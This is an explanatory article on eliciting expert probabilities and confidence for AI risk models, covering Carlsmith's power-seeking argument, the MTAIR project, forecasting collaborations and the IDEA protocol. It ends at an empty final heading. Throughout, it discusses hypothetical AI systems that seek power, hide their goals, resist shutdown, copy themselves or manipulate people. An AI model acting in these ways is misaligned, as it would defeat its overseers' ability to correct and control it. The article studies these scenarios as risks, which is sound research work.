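# Eliciting and using expert confidence about debated assumptions in AI risk models

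## Debated assumptions, confidence and the problem with averaging

An AI risk model sets out the steps by which an AI system could cause harm and assigns a probability to each. Researchers build these models to estimate how likely a disaster is and to find the steps where a safeguard would help most. Many of the steps have no past cases to count, so the probabilities have to come from experts, through a structured procedure called elicitation. The experts disagree, often widely, about the numbers and also about some of the assumptions behind the model. In 2021 the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) proposed recording how much confidence each expert opinion on such an assumption deserves and carrying that confidence into the final estimate.

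*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, traces the basic technique to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Engineers on that study split the catastrophic failure of a nuclear plant into smaller events, gave each one a probability and calculated the overall probability. This works when engineers can list in advance most of the ways a machine might fail, but nobody can do that for an AI system that operates in open-ended settings. Jackson and colleagues add that people disagree about both the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios and the values of the key quantities. These catastrophes have not happened, so there are no outcomes to check a model against. The code of practice under the EU AI Act nevertheless asks developers of the most advanced systems for "state of the art" risk modeling, without defining the phrase.

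### Carlsmith's six propositions

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a model simple enough to check by hand. Carlsmith worries that, because power is useful for almost any objective, a capable AI system with a flawed objective might try to gain and keep power over people, and would resist their attempts to stop it. He limits the argument to what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (such as science or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand with reasonable accuracy what gaining power would do for those plans.

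The argument has six propositions, all about the period up to 2070. The running product in the last column is calculated from his figures.

| Proposition | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
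| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier propositions are true, because the chance that two things both happen equals the chance of the first times the chance of the second *supposing the first has happened*. The same rule extends to six. The 65% for proposition 4 is therefore the chance of trillion-dollar damage in a world where people can build APS systems, badly want to, and find safe ones much harder to build, not the chance as seen from 2021. Someone who forgets this condition will usually give too low a number, which makes the final product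 too low as well.

Carlsmith calls his 5% estimate "highly-unstable" and reports that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever considerations were on his mind. When he used low-end and high-end values for all the premises, the result ranged from roughly 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He also warns that the propositions are too loosely worded for a prediction market, so two people who disagree about one of them may be interpreting it differently.

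Splitting the argument into a chain of steps can also make the estimate too low. People struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have come true, and they hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so each extra step tends to lower the total. A power-seeking catastrophe could also happen even if one of the six propositions is false, which makes the product a lower bound. As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The match is only weakly reassuring, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions. But he fairly replies to critics of long chains that a short argument can hide just as many steps that all have to come true.

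### Disputes over numbers and disputes over premises

Suppose one expert gives even odds that an AI system far beyond human ability will exist by 2030, and another is 90% sure that none will exist before 2050. They disagree about a date. As long as they mean the same thing by such a system, they can look at the same trends and will eventually be able to tell who was closer. Disagreements about Proposition 1 in Carlsmith's chain are mostly of this kind.

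Proposition 3 also raises the question of whether AI will be aligned by default, that is, whether ordinary development will produce systems that pursue what their makers intend. Some people think it will. Others hold that vanishingly few of all possible AI systems are aligned. A more modest claim is that at least some possible systems are misaligned. The first claim is about the systems developers will actually build, while the other two are about every system that could be built, so the three aren't high, low and middling estimates of one quantity. A person could accept that aligned systems are a tiny fraction of the possible ones and still expect training to produce them reliably. Two experts might even both assign 40% to proposition 3 for entirely different reasons.

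A premise like this is a *debated assumption*, meaning that competent experts dispute it, often because they hold different concepts or theories and not only different numbers. Each rival answer to it is a *position*. A claim is a *crux* for someone if changing their mind about it would substantially change their estimate of the final risk. Proposition 3 is clearly a crux, because with Carlsmith's other five numbers held fixed, raising its probability from 5% to 95% raises the total risk from about 0.6% to about 12%. The real range is probably wider, because someone who thinks alignment is very hard will tend to give the later propositions higher probabilities too.

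Parts of a model that look settled can also depend on debated assumptions. Carlsmith gave proposition 6 a probability of 95%, though he admits that he had not thought about it very much. A reader who believes that all sufficiently intelligent minds converge on good objectives could accept every earlier step and reject this one. Carlsmith thinks the "intrinsic rightness" of an objective is a bad reason to expect such convergence. Forecasting records will not settle this disagreement because it is about the nature of value.

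Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast to try to measure how common disputes of this kind are. They had several language models break the guests' arguments about AI into premises and compare optimists about existential risk with pessimists, pair by pair. For each pair that disagreed, the models looked for the "root" divergences, those that would not go away if the two speakers settled something else first. On average, 40.1% of the root divergences concerned causes (what leads to what), 25.7% were forecasts, 19.0% concerned current facts and 11.1% were value judgments. Current facts made up a larger share, 38.6%, of the premises in these arguments.

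One of their pairs is the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled in the long term. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability will increase gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a population of good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. They also disagree about whether the long history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a risk that allows no second chance.

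Koçak and colleagues conclude that people can update forecasts as evidence accumulates, that research and critical tests can narrow causal disputes, and that disputes about definitions or values need translation or negotiation. The point about causal disputes seems optimistic for existential risk, because many of the causal claims are about systems that do not exist yet, and only a failure could decisively test the claim that "failures will be recoverable". The percentages are based on podcast guests' statements, as sorted by language models, so they are better as a rough picture of the debate than as a measurement of expert belief. Still, they make it hard to argue that the two sides disagree simply because they have different information.

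### What MTAIR proposed in 2021

The MTAIR project aimed to map these disputes and use the map for calculations. David Manheim introduced it in July 2021 in a sequence of online posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a model that grew out of an earlier diagram of cruxes by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The model covers arguments by analogy, the possible paths to high-level machine intelligence, and the ways people might lose control of it. In the software version, each hypothesis or crux is a node, arrows show which nodes affect which, and the output is the likelihood of various failures.

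The standard way to fill in such a model is to show the diagram to experts and correct it until they agree on its structure. The analyst then asks them for a probability at each node, perhaps averages the answers, and has a computer draw thousands of random cases to get a distribution for the outcome. The MTAIR team thought this would fail for AI risk at the first step, because the experts do not agree on the structure. The team also wanted to understand the disputes first, rather than extract a "correct" answer to questions that rest on disputed assumptions.

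The team still saw value in the numbers, because anyone who makes a decision about AI is already acting on implicit probabilities, and it is better to state them openly. Unresolved debate is also a form of uncertainty, which gives a decision maker reason to draw on several viewpoints instead of picking one. The team therefore proposed that the probability estimates include measures of experts' confidence in their opinions about the debated assumptions. An expert would either give a best-guess probability and say how confident they were in it, or give a distribution of expected outcomes. The team also wanted to account for analogies. Someone who expects progress to continue because it has continued so far has no explicit model of hardware or software, but their extrapolation depends on implicit answers to several of the debated questions.

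The second part of the proposal was to model *meta-uncertainties*, the team's term for considerations that a rational decision maker should take into account but that match no particular question in the model. The leading example was the reliability of long-range forecasting. Others were the reliability of expert elicitation, the chance that the model has the wrong structure, the choice of past cases to compare AI with, cognitive biases, and the possibility of something nobody has thought of. If long-range forecasting is poor, all of the model's outputs deserve less confidence.

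That last step is complicated. Suppose a model gives a 5% risk and its user then learns that forecasts of this type are usually bad. The user might lower the estimate, because elaborate stories about the future tend to be wrong, or raise it, because 5% was itself a rather precise claim that things will probably be fine. The user might also keep the 5% but widen the range around it. The proposal had no formula for making this adjustment, or for turning an expert's stated confidence into a number the model could use.

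Much of this work was still only planned. The team had tried its first exercise, in which participants sort cards with AI terms into piles, only internally and not yet with outside experts. It had not worked out how to summarize the results other than through long qualitative discussion. It had also not settled who counts as an expert, or whether experts would be more useful proposing ways to think about a problem while practiced forecasters supply the probabilities. The team listed several ways to represent confidence mathematically and leaned, for simplicity, toward a *second-order distribution*, which is a probability distribution over what a probability should be. It acknowledged that the conceptual map might be more useful than any numbers, and that it might learn little from the planned exercises. Some measure of confidence was still needed. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential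 Risk*, which presents the project's 2023 software model, notes that two experts may answer the same question with 15% and 80%.

### Probability, confidence and reliability weight

In ordinary speech "confidence" often means probability, but it can also mean how well supported an estimate is. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, the Effective Altruism Forum discussion page for Carlsmith's report, pointed out that a 5% chance of disaster amounts to being about 95% confident that there won't be one, and found this "an awful lot of confidence". That is a reasonable complaint about the probability, but Carlsmith had called the same number highly unstable. He thought disaster unlikely, and he did not think his estimate was well supported. MTAIR's own proposal mixes the two senses, with "50% confidence" in an arrival date in one place and confidence *in an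 estimate* in another.

Two people can give the same *probability* with different *confidence*, meaning how well supported the stated probability is. Suppose Ruth has logged her commuter train for the last 200 mornings. It was late on 60 of them, so she puts the chance that it is late tomorrow at 30%. Sam, who moved to town yesterday, also guesses 30%, but his estimate has much less support. If the train is late on each of the next five mornings, Ruth's log will show 65 late trains in 205, or 32%, so she will barely change her estimate. Sam will probably raise his above one half.

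A third person, who has to plan a meeting, asks both of them and wants a single figure. She must decide how much each answer counts, and the number she gives to each is a *reliability weight*. It need not follow from how sure Ruth and Sam sound. If Sam used to run timetables for another railway, she may give his answer some weight despite his one day in town. If she learns that Ruth works for the company's press office and slants her figures, she may cut Ruth's weight despite her log. Probability and confidence describe a person's answer and the support behind it, whereas whoever combines the answers chooses the weight and can get it wrong.

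An assumption can also have a confidence level of its own, regardless of who holds it. Jackson and colleagues recommend that the people who maintain a risk model record the evidence and confidence level behind each of its assumptions, so that when news arrives they can see which ones it has probably overturned. Such a record would show that proposition 3 has weaker support than, say, a count of past cyberattacks. The maintainers would still have to decide how to combine the judgments of two experts who reject each other's view of proposition 3.

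### Ada and Ben

A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if two claims, A and B, are both true. Claim A might be that ordinary training leaves advanced AI systems with goals nobody intended, and claim B that people fail to correct the problem in time. Ada and Ben are equally qualified experts. Ada gives each claim a probability of 0.9, while Ben gives each 0.1. Both consider the claims independent.

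If an analyst has no reason to prefer either expert and averages their probabilities, the result is 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, a view that neither expert holds. Ada and Ben disagree because they have different theories of how AI systems acquire goals, not because they are making noisy estimates of the same thing. A is very likely on Ada's theory and very unlikely on Ben's. Averaging is more sensible for two guesses at an arrival date, since the truth may well lie between them and the errors may partly cancel.

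## Choosing the experts and stating the assumptions

Ada and Ben may not disagree. Claim A was that ordinary training leaves advanced AI systems with goals nobody intended. Ada might count a chatbot that flatters its users, while Ben might count only a system that would work against its makers for months. In that case, each could accept the other's number once they had explained what they were counting. If the analyst goes straight on to ask how confident they are, and both answer "very", the analyst will record a strong disagreement even though they were answering different questions.

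The MTAIR team therefore wanted to know how people understood its questions before asking for any numbers. One of its examples was whether "mesa-optimizers" will emerge. A mesa-optimizer is, roughly, a trained AI system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, possibly not the one its developers trained it for. Researchers dispute the definition, so their answers would not all be about the same thing. People who have never worried about the problem probably couldn't give a useful answer, and a survey without their answers will tend to overstate how worried experts are.

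### Sorting cards

The team's first tool was pile sorting, which it adapted from sociology and anthropology. A participant gets cards with terms related to AI and AI safety, and groups them in whatever way seems useful for understanding the terms. While sorting, they explain their reasons and mention anything they are unsure of. They can write new cards for terms they think are missing, and they copy cards that belong in two piles, which happens often. The facilitator asks what a term means to them, why they put certain cards together, how the piles relate to each other and whether other people in the field would agree. The session produces a final layout and notes on the open questions.

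The team planned to compare how the experts sorted the terms to see where their ideas conflict. If one expert puts "deception" in a pile with software faults and another puts it with long-term planning, the analyst knows that the first will interpret a question about the chance of deceptive AI as being about quality control and the second as being about strategy. A questionnaire would probably have missed this difference, because its writer has already decided how the terms fit together.

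In a simple pile sort, an analyst can count how many people put each pair of cards together and look for clusters. These counts are hard to interpret when participants can invent cards and put one card in several piles. Two experts can also make the same pile for different reasons, such as that the things in it have a common cause or are all hard to detect. The MTAIR team therefore had to rely on qualitative discussion, which is enough for rewording a question but doesn't produce numbers to use in a model. Its internal trials also couldn't show whether pile sorting catches misunderstandings that an ordinary trial run of a survey would miss.

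### Splitting a vague claim

Carlsmith's third proposition shows that one sentence can contain more than one claim. The comments under *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* include notes from a workshop where research fellows worked through the software version of his argument. They discussed the proposition as "alignment is hard", but to make the rest of the argument follow, they had to read it as claiming both that at least one APS system somewhere is misaligned and that any given deployed system has a reasonable chance of being misaligned.

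On that reading, well-behaved APS systems could still exist alongside the bad ones, which makes proposition 4 much harder to answer. An expert has to consider worlds where aligned systems are already helping with defense, where early accidents have provoked a strong response, where one system improves too quickly for anyone to react, and where every system is misaligned and the takeover is slow. The expert then has to estimate the chance of trillion-dollar damage in each world and average the estimates, which few people are likely to do before giving a figure such as 65%.

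Several of the fellows suggested splitting proposition 3 into how likely people are to build misaligned systems (3a) and how hard it is to create aligned ones (3b). They also thought the model should make clear how detecting misalignment would affect the decision to deploy. The questions below are one possible way to word the three parts.

| Part of "alignment is hard" | A question an expert could answer |
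|---|---|
| 3a. People build misaligned systems | If companies can build APS systems by 2070, what is the chance that at least one of those they build seeks power in ways they did not intend? |
| 3b. Aligned systems are harder to build | How much more time and money would an equally capable system without this flaw take? |
| Detection | If a system has the flaw, what is the chance that its developers notice before they deploy it? |

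Two experts who both gave 40% for the original proposition might disagree about every row. One might think that flawed systems are almost certain to arise but easy to catch, and the other that they are rare but almost impossible to catch. The experts would also recommend different safeguards.

The fellows agreed that "advanced capabilities", part of the definition of an APS system, was also too vague. They suggested replacing it with measurable skills, such as hacking, economic manipulation or spreading propaganda. The order in which skills develop also matters. A system that understands its situation before it can plan well might make clumsy attempts to manipulate people, which would give a useful warning. A system with dangerous technical skills but little understanding or ability to plan might still design and release a bioweapon.

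An analyst also can't just substitute forecasts about a better-known term. People usually define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by performance on a broad range of tasks, and "transformative AI" by its effect on the world. APS systems only need to match people at the tasks that matter for a takeover. According to the workshop notes, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably come before transformative AI and perhaps before AGI, whereas the researcher Matthew Barnett puts them between AGI and transformative AI. Anyone who uses an AGI forecast for Carlsmith's first proposition is implicitly taking a position on when APS systems will arrive relative to AGI.

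### Looking for cruxes together

Splitting every claim this way soon produces more questions than an expert will answer, so the analyst has to pick the ones that matter. Koçak and colleagues sorted statements people had already made in public, which takes none of the experts' time. But this method can't show how far a different answer would change anyone's estimate of the risk, so someone still has to ask the experts.

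In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and 11 who were concerned that it would. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would most change their estimates of the risk by 2100.

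The estimates barely moved. The median skeptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%, although many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain this, since the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute also judged that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, but one commenter on its report noted that the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's position omitted that group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

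One of the strongest cruxes the search found was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would raise their estimates after a real demonstration. Without such a finding, the concerned group would worry less, because several more years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. In general, though, the two groups cared about different questions. The concerned group's highest-ranked cruxes tended to be about alignment research, while the skeptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking. The near-term economic effects of AI, though often debated, weren't a strong crux for either group.

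The institute expected one of the best cruxes to close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair, or roughly 5%. Such figures tend to be small because an answer can be expected to bring two people's estimates closer only if they disagree in advance about what it will be. Each person's current estimate should already be an average of what they would believe after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by how likely they consider each answer. So if two people agree on how likely a "yes" is, the gap between them after the answer will on average be no smaller than it is today. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* notes that superforecasters in an earlier tournament agreed with domain experts on many quantitative predictions about AI but still disagreed about the risk.

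Much of the remaining dispute was about the more distant future. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains (medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The groups' median probabilities were much closer for a wider set of terrible outcomes, including very low well-being, over the next thousand years (40% for the concerned and 30% for the skeptics).

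The groups also started from different worldviews. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. How much to trust such arguments is a debated assumption about how to reason, and no finding from METR will settle it directly. The essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* makes a related objection to the whole approach. People who disagree often see the world differently, so a shared list of conditional questions may miss the concepts that one of them uses. The essay suggests trying another person's breakdown of the problem with one's own probabilities.

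Most of the 2023 questions are due to resolve in 2030, so the institute can't yet say which group made better short-term forecasts. Its chief executive has since reported that superforecasters and domain experts have so far agreed relatively closely about AI-related biological and cyber risks, so the extinction question looks like an unusually hard case.

### Conditional trees and the value of an answer

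*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes another method from the same institute, which starts with individual interviews. The team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The interviewee then brainstormed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and would raise this probability a lot. They picked the best event, added detail and gave a new probability of extinction, supposing that the event had happened. The interviewer repeated this for two later dates, following a path of increasing danger. The result is a small tree of events with a revised estimate at each step.

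The team then turned the interview material into 75 questions with definite rules for deciding the answer. One question began as an interviewee's suggestion, the development of AI that fits Carlsmith's APS definition. The final version asked whether, by 2030, Carlsmith would say he was at least 90% confident that such a system existed, with a panel of experts as a fallback. Anyone can check the answer to that version, but it depends partly on Carlsmith's judgment.

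To rank the questions, the team used a measure it calls the *value of information*: how much learning the answer would change a person's estimate, averaged over the possible answers. Let p be their current probability of extinction and q their probability after they learn the answer. The size of the change is

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The value of information is the size of the change after a "yes" times the chance of a "yes", plus the same product for a "no".

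Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system will resist shutdown in a public test. If one does, she will raise her estimate to 30%, and otherwise she will lower it to 5%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The formula gives 0.154 for the rise and 0.017 for the fall, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017, or about 0.044.

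That number means little by itself, so the team divides it by the most she could learn, which is the value of being told whether extinction will happen. This maximum is −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p), or 0.325 for her, so the shutdown question is worth about 14% of a perfect answer. A far more dramatic event, which would raise her estimate to 60% but has only a 1% chance of happening, is worth just 2.4%, because she will almost certainly learn that it didn't happen and lower her estimate only to about 9.5%. Dividing by the maximum also makes comparisons between people fairer, since someone who starts at one in a million has very little left to learn.

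Eight superforecasters rated the questions. The team compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. But even the best one, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and a weak response, was worth only 6.3% of a perfect answer, against 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because there were so few raters and some of their forecasts were very quick.

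The choice of raters also matters because a question's value depends on who is asking it. The superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harms, while the experts also valued questions about whether alignment had succeeded. Keeping only the superforecasters' favorites might have excluded some of the debated assumptions the experts cared about most. McCaslin and colleagues also found that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events, and regretted not asking during the interviews how likely each event was.

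The institute later opened part of this exercise to the public. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on a forecasting site, lets anyone forecast the extinction question, four of the most informative indicators, and the chance of extinction given each indicator. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, once the answers start to arrive in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would. This test would be valuable because the ranking depends on people's predictions about their own future beliefs.

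### Asking about the steps or the outcome

All of this assumes that it helps to ask experts about the parts of a risk model. An analyst could instead ask each expert for the final risk. A 2026 exchange over the work of SaferAI, an organization that builds quantitative models of AI risk, set out the case for each approach. SaferAI had built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each one multiplies the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage per success, and then breaks these factors down further. For one model, nine cybersecurity experts estimated quantities such as the chance that a given type of attacker could complete a given step against a given target, with help from an AI system that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. That model took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

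A critic suggested showing the experts everything the AI system can do and asking them for the likely annual damage. He argued that multiplying narrow estimates leaves out considerations that could outweigh the rest. For example, if a type of attack becomes very profitable, the number of attacks may rise sharply, and if losses mount, defenders will spend more. An expert who estimates the total directly can allow for these changes, whereas SaferAI's model treated its inputs as independent and held defenses constant. The critic still wanted experts to explain their answers, with explicit models where useful, so that others could audit them.

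SaferAI replied that experts had told it narrow questions were easier to reason about, and that groups agreed on the answers more easily. Experts often interpreted even narrow questions differently, so with a broad question each might silently imagine a different scenario. A model with explicit parts also shows where the risk comes from, which helps people decide what to fix. The team cited a textbook that refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 that support breaking questions down. But it conceded that the studies might not apply to its models, and that errors in combining the parts might cancel the benefit.

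The critic was right not to be persuaded by the point about agreement. If experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the analyst has hidden that disagreement by choosing the structure for them. This matters even more for debated assumptions, because experts often dispute the structure itself. When Open Philanthropy asked AI safety researchers to put numbers on Carlsmith's propositions, a few were reluctant to accept his breakdown, and the software model leaves their totals blank. SaferAI itself is taking a more qualitative approach to the risk that people lose control of AI.

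For a disputed model, it is probably worth asking experts for both the probability of each proposition and the overall probability of disaster. If an expert's answers for the six propositions multiply to 5% but she puts the total at 20%, she may have made a mistake, or she may believe in a route to disaster that the model leaves out. The analyst can ask her which it is before combining her numbers with other experts'.

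### Who counts as an expert on a concept

Cybersecurity specialists are an obvious choice for questions about cyberattacks, but it is less clear whom to ask whether advanced AI will be aligned by default. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* quotes Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who once wrote that no existing field could be considered "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. He thought nobody clearly qualified as an expert, and nobody he knew of had clearly thought about these risks more than the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the staff of MIRI, a small AI safety institute. Having thought about a question for a long time is some qualification, but people usually do so because they already find the question important.

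The MTAIR team thought the right experts depend on the question. AI safety researchers are a natural choice for explaining terms like "mesa-optimizer", since they coined much of the vocabulary. Machine-learning researchers are needed for claims about what training does to a neural network, and evolutionary biologists or cognitive scientists for arguments that rely on human evolution or human minds. The team planned to put many questions to several groups and to learn which concepts they used in answering. Generalist forecasters could then assign probabilities to the well-defined claims, although their track records come from questions that were resolved within a few years.

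Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, shows how much the choice of experts could matter. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as protecting themselves. The participants least concerned about AI safety were the least familiar with concepts like this one. Field concluded that people communicating about AI safety should start by clarifying its basic concepts.

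Learning the concepts may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to learn them, and someone who finds the framework unconvincing has little reason to study its vocabulary. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. An analyst who admits only experts who know the concepts will get a more worried panel, but if she admits everyone, some will be guessing at what the questions mean.

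The adversarial collaboration provides some evidence that unfamiliarity doesn't explain most of the dispute. Its skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could describe the other side's case reasonably well, but still ended at 0.12%. However, they were mostly superforecasters, and machine-learning researchers might respond differently to the same reading.

An analyst can avoid excluding people who don't know the field's vocabulary by explaining each claim in plain words, having every participant restate it, and only then asking for a probability. She can also recruit people with a range of views, though this is difficult. McCaslin and colleagues wanted experts with high and low estimates of the risk, and experts who expected fast and slow AI progress. They recruited through their funders and their own networks, and 13 of their 21 experts put the chance of extinction by 2100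 above 10%, while only one put it below 1%. The median expert in the institute's earlier tournament had said 3%, so an average from this panel would have represented the team's contacts better than the field.

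## Asking experts how confident they are

Suppose two experts each give a 40% chance that advanced AI will be aligned by default, but one has studied the question for ten years and the other first heard it this morning. The analyst needs a second question to distinguish their answers. That question can be worded in several ways, which measure different things.

### Five ways to ask

The sample questions below are about alignment by default, except the range question, which is about how much extra time it takes to build an aligned system.

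| Form | Sample question | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Give a lowest and a highest number of extra months, so that you are 80% sure the true number lies between them. | Uncertainty about a quantity |
| Distribution over the probability | Spread 100 points over these bands for the chance of alignment by default: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–100%. | How far the probability might reasonably be from the best estimate |
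| Movement on new evidence | What would your probability be if researchers caught a trained system hiding its real goals? What if they looked hard and found nothing? | How firmly the existing support holds the estimate in place |
| Evidence for and against | From 0 (none) to 10 (nearly conclusive), how strong is the evidence for alignment by default? How strong is the evidence against it? | The amount of evidence on each side |
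| Self-rated expertise | From 1 to 5, how well do you know the research on how training shapes an AI system's goals? | The expert's opinion of their own knowledge |

A range works well for the extra months, because the work will take some definite time, which the range will either contain or miss. It works badly for a claim that is simply true or false, because the outcome can't show what the right probability was. Suppose an expert gives alignment by default a 40% chance, "somewhere between 20% and 60%". She may mean that her estimate drifts between those limits from day to day, as Carlsmith's did between about 1% and 10%, that sensible colleagues would all give numbers in that range, or that she expects to end up somewhere in it after more research. Unless the analyst says which of these he wants, experts will probably give him a mixture. The widths are also hard to compare across claims,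 since a range around 95% can extend only five points upward.

A full distribution over the probability, which the MTAIR team leaned toward, has the same problem. It makes sense for Ruth and Sam's train, which has a long-run rate of lateness. Ruth can estimate that rate from her log to within a few percentage points, so she would put nearly all her weight close to 30%, while Sam would spread his widely. Nobody has a comparable log of civilizations that built advanced AI. An expert can still fill in the bands, but it is unclear what she would be uncertain about, other than her own future beliefs.

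It is simpler to ask experts directly how much a particular finding would change their estimates. Suppose both experts think there is an even chance that researchers will catch a system hiding its goals. If they do, the first expert would lower her estimate from 40% to 25%, and otherwise she would raise it to 55%. The second expert would move only to 38% or 42%. Both pairs average to 40%, as they should, but the first expert's estimate depends much more on this finding.

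An expert who says a finding would barely change his estimate may already have strong evidence, may consider the finding irrelevant, or may be stubborn. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, skeptics and concerned participants cared about different findings, so asking about only one finding would have made one side look more confident than it was. The analyst can reduce this problem by asking each expert which finding would change their estimate most, and then asking every expert about all of those findings.

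Separate ratings of the evidence for and against also suit a yes-or-no claim. Two experts may both say 50%, one because he sees almost no evidence either way (ratings of 1 and 1) and the other because she sees a strong case on both sides (8 and 8). A single probability hides this difference. But experts may disagree about what counts as evidence. A skeptic who gives little weight to theoretical arguments might rate the evidence for misalignment at 1 after reading the same papers as someone who rates it at 7.

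Self-rated expertise is the easiest measure to collect, and it fits any kind of claim because it describes the expert rather than the answer. It does not show how confident the expert is in that answer, since someone can know the literature on alignment by default very well and conclude from it that nobody knows much about the question.

For a debated assumption, it is probably best to ask experts how likely it is to be true, then how much each of two or three named findings would change that probability, and then to ask them to rate the case for and against it, with written reasons. Ranges are better suited to costs, dates and rates.

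### The IDEA protocol

Experts who answer these questions alone may miss evidence that a colleague knows about, but in an open meeting they may defer to the most senior person. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is a compromise. Experts answer separately and give reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers until they converge. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a three-round study typically takes three to four months.

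The IDEA protocol is a variant that adds a live discussion and does not aim for consensus. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how SaferAI runs it:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the risk model and the background material, then makes a private estimate of every quantity and writes down the reasons.
2. Discuss: the facilitators collect the estimates and bring the experts together to talk about the largest disagreements.
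3. Estimate: each expert makes a second private estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. Aggregate: the analysts combine the second estimates mathematically.

The discussion is meant to let experts share evidence and find out whether they have read the question the same way. Those who still disagree afterward can keep their numbers.

For each quantity, experts give four answers in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the two limits. Asking for the limits first is meant to stop people from fixing on a best guess and adding a small margin to each side. Experts choose their own confidence level because people seem to be better at judging a range they have already given than at producing one to match a set level.

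This leaves the analyst with ranges at different levels. One expert may be 70% confident in hers and another 95% confident in his, so the widths are not comparable. The usual remedy, which Hemming and colleagues (2018) give in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol*, is to stretch or shrink each side of the range in proportion:

new distance from best guess = old distance × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence).

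Suppose an expert's best guess is that an aligned system would take 11 extra months, and she is 70% confident that it would take between 4 and 25. These limits are 7 months below and 14 months above her best guess. To convert the range to 90% confidence, the analyst multiplies both distances by 90/70, which gives 9 and 18. The new range is 2 to 29 months.

This is a rule of thumb. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve, the multiplier would be about 1.59 instead of 1.29, so the rule may leave the range too narrow. When the quantity is a probability, stretching can also push a limit below 0% or above 100%, and the analyst then has to reset it to 0% or 100%. The bigger problem is that the rule depends on the expert's stated confidence being accurate. If an expert claims 100% confidence, the rule narrows their range by a tenth, which is the wrong correction if they are overconfident.

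### Whether experts know how much they know

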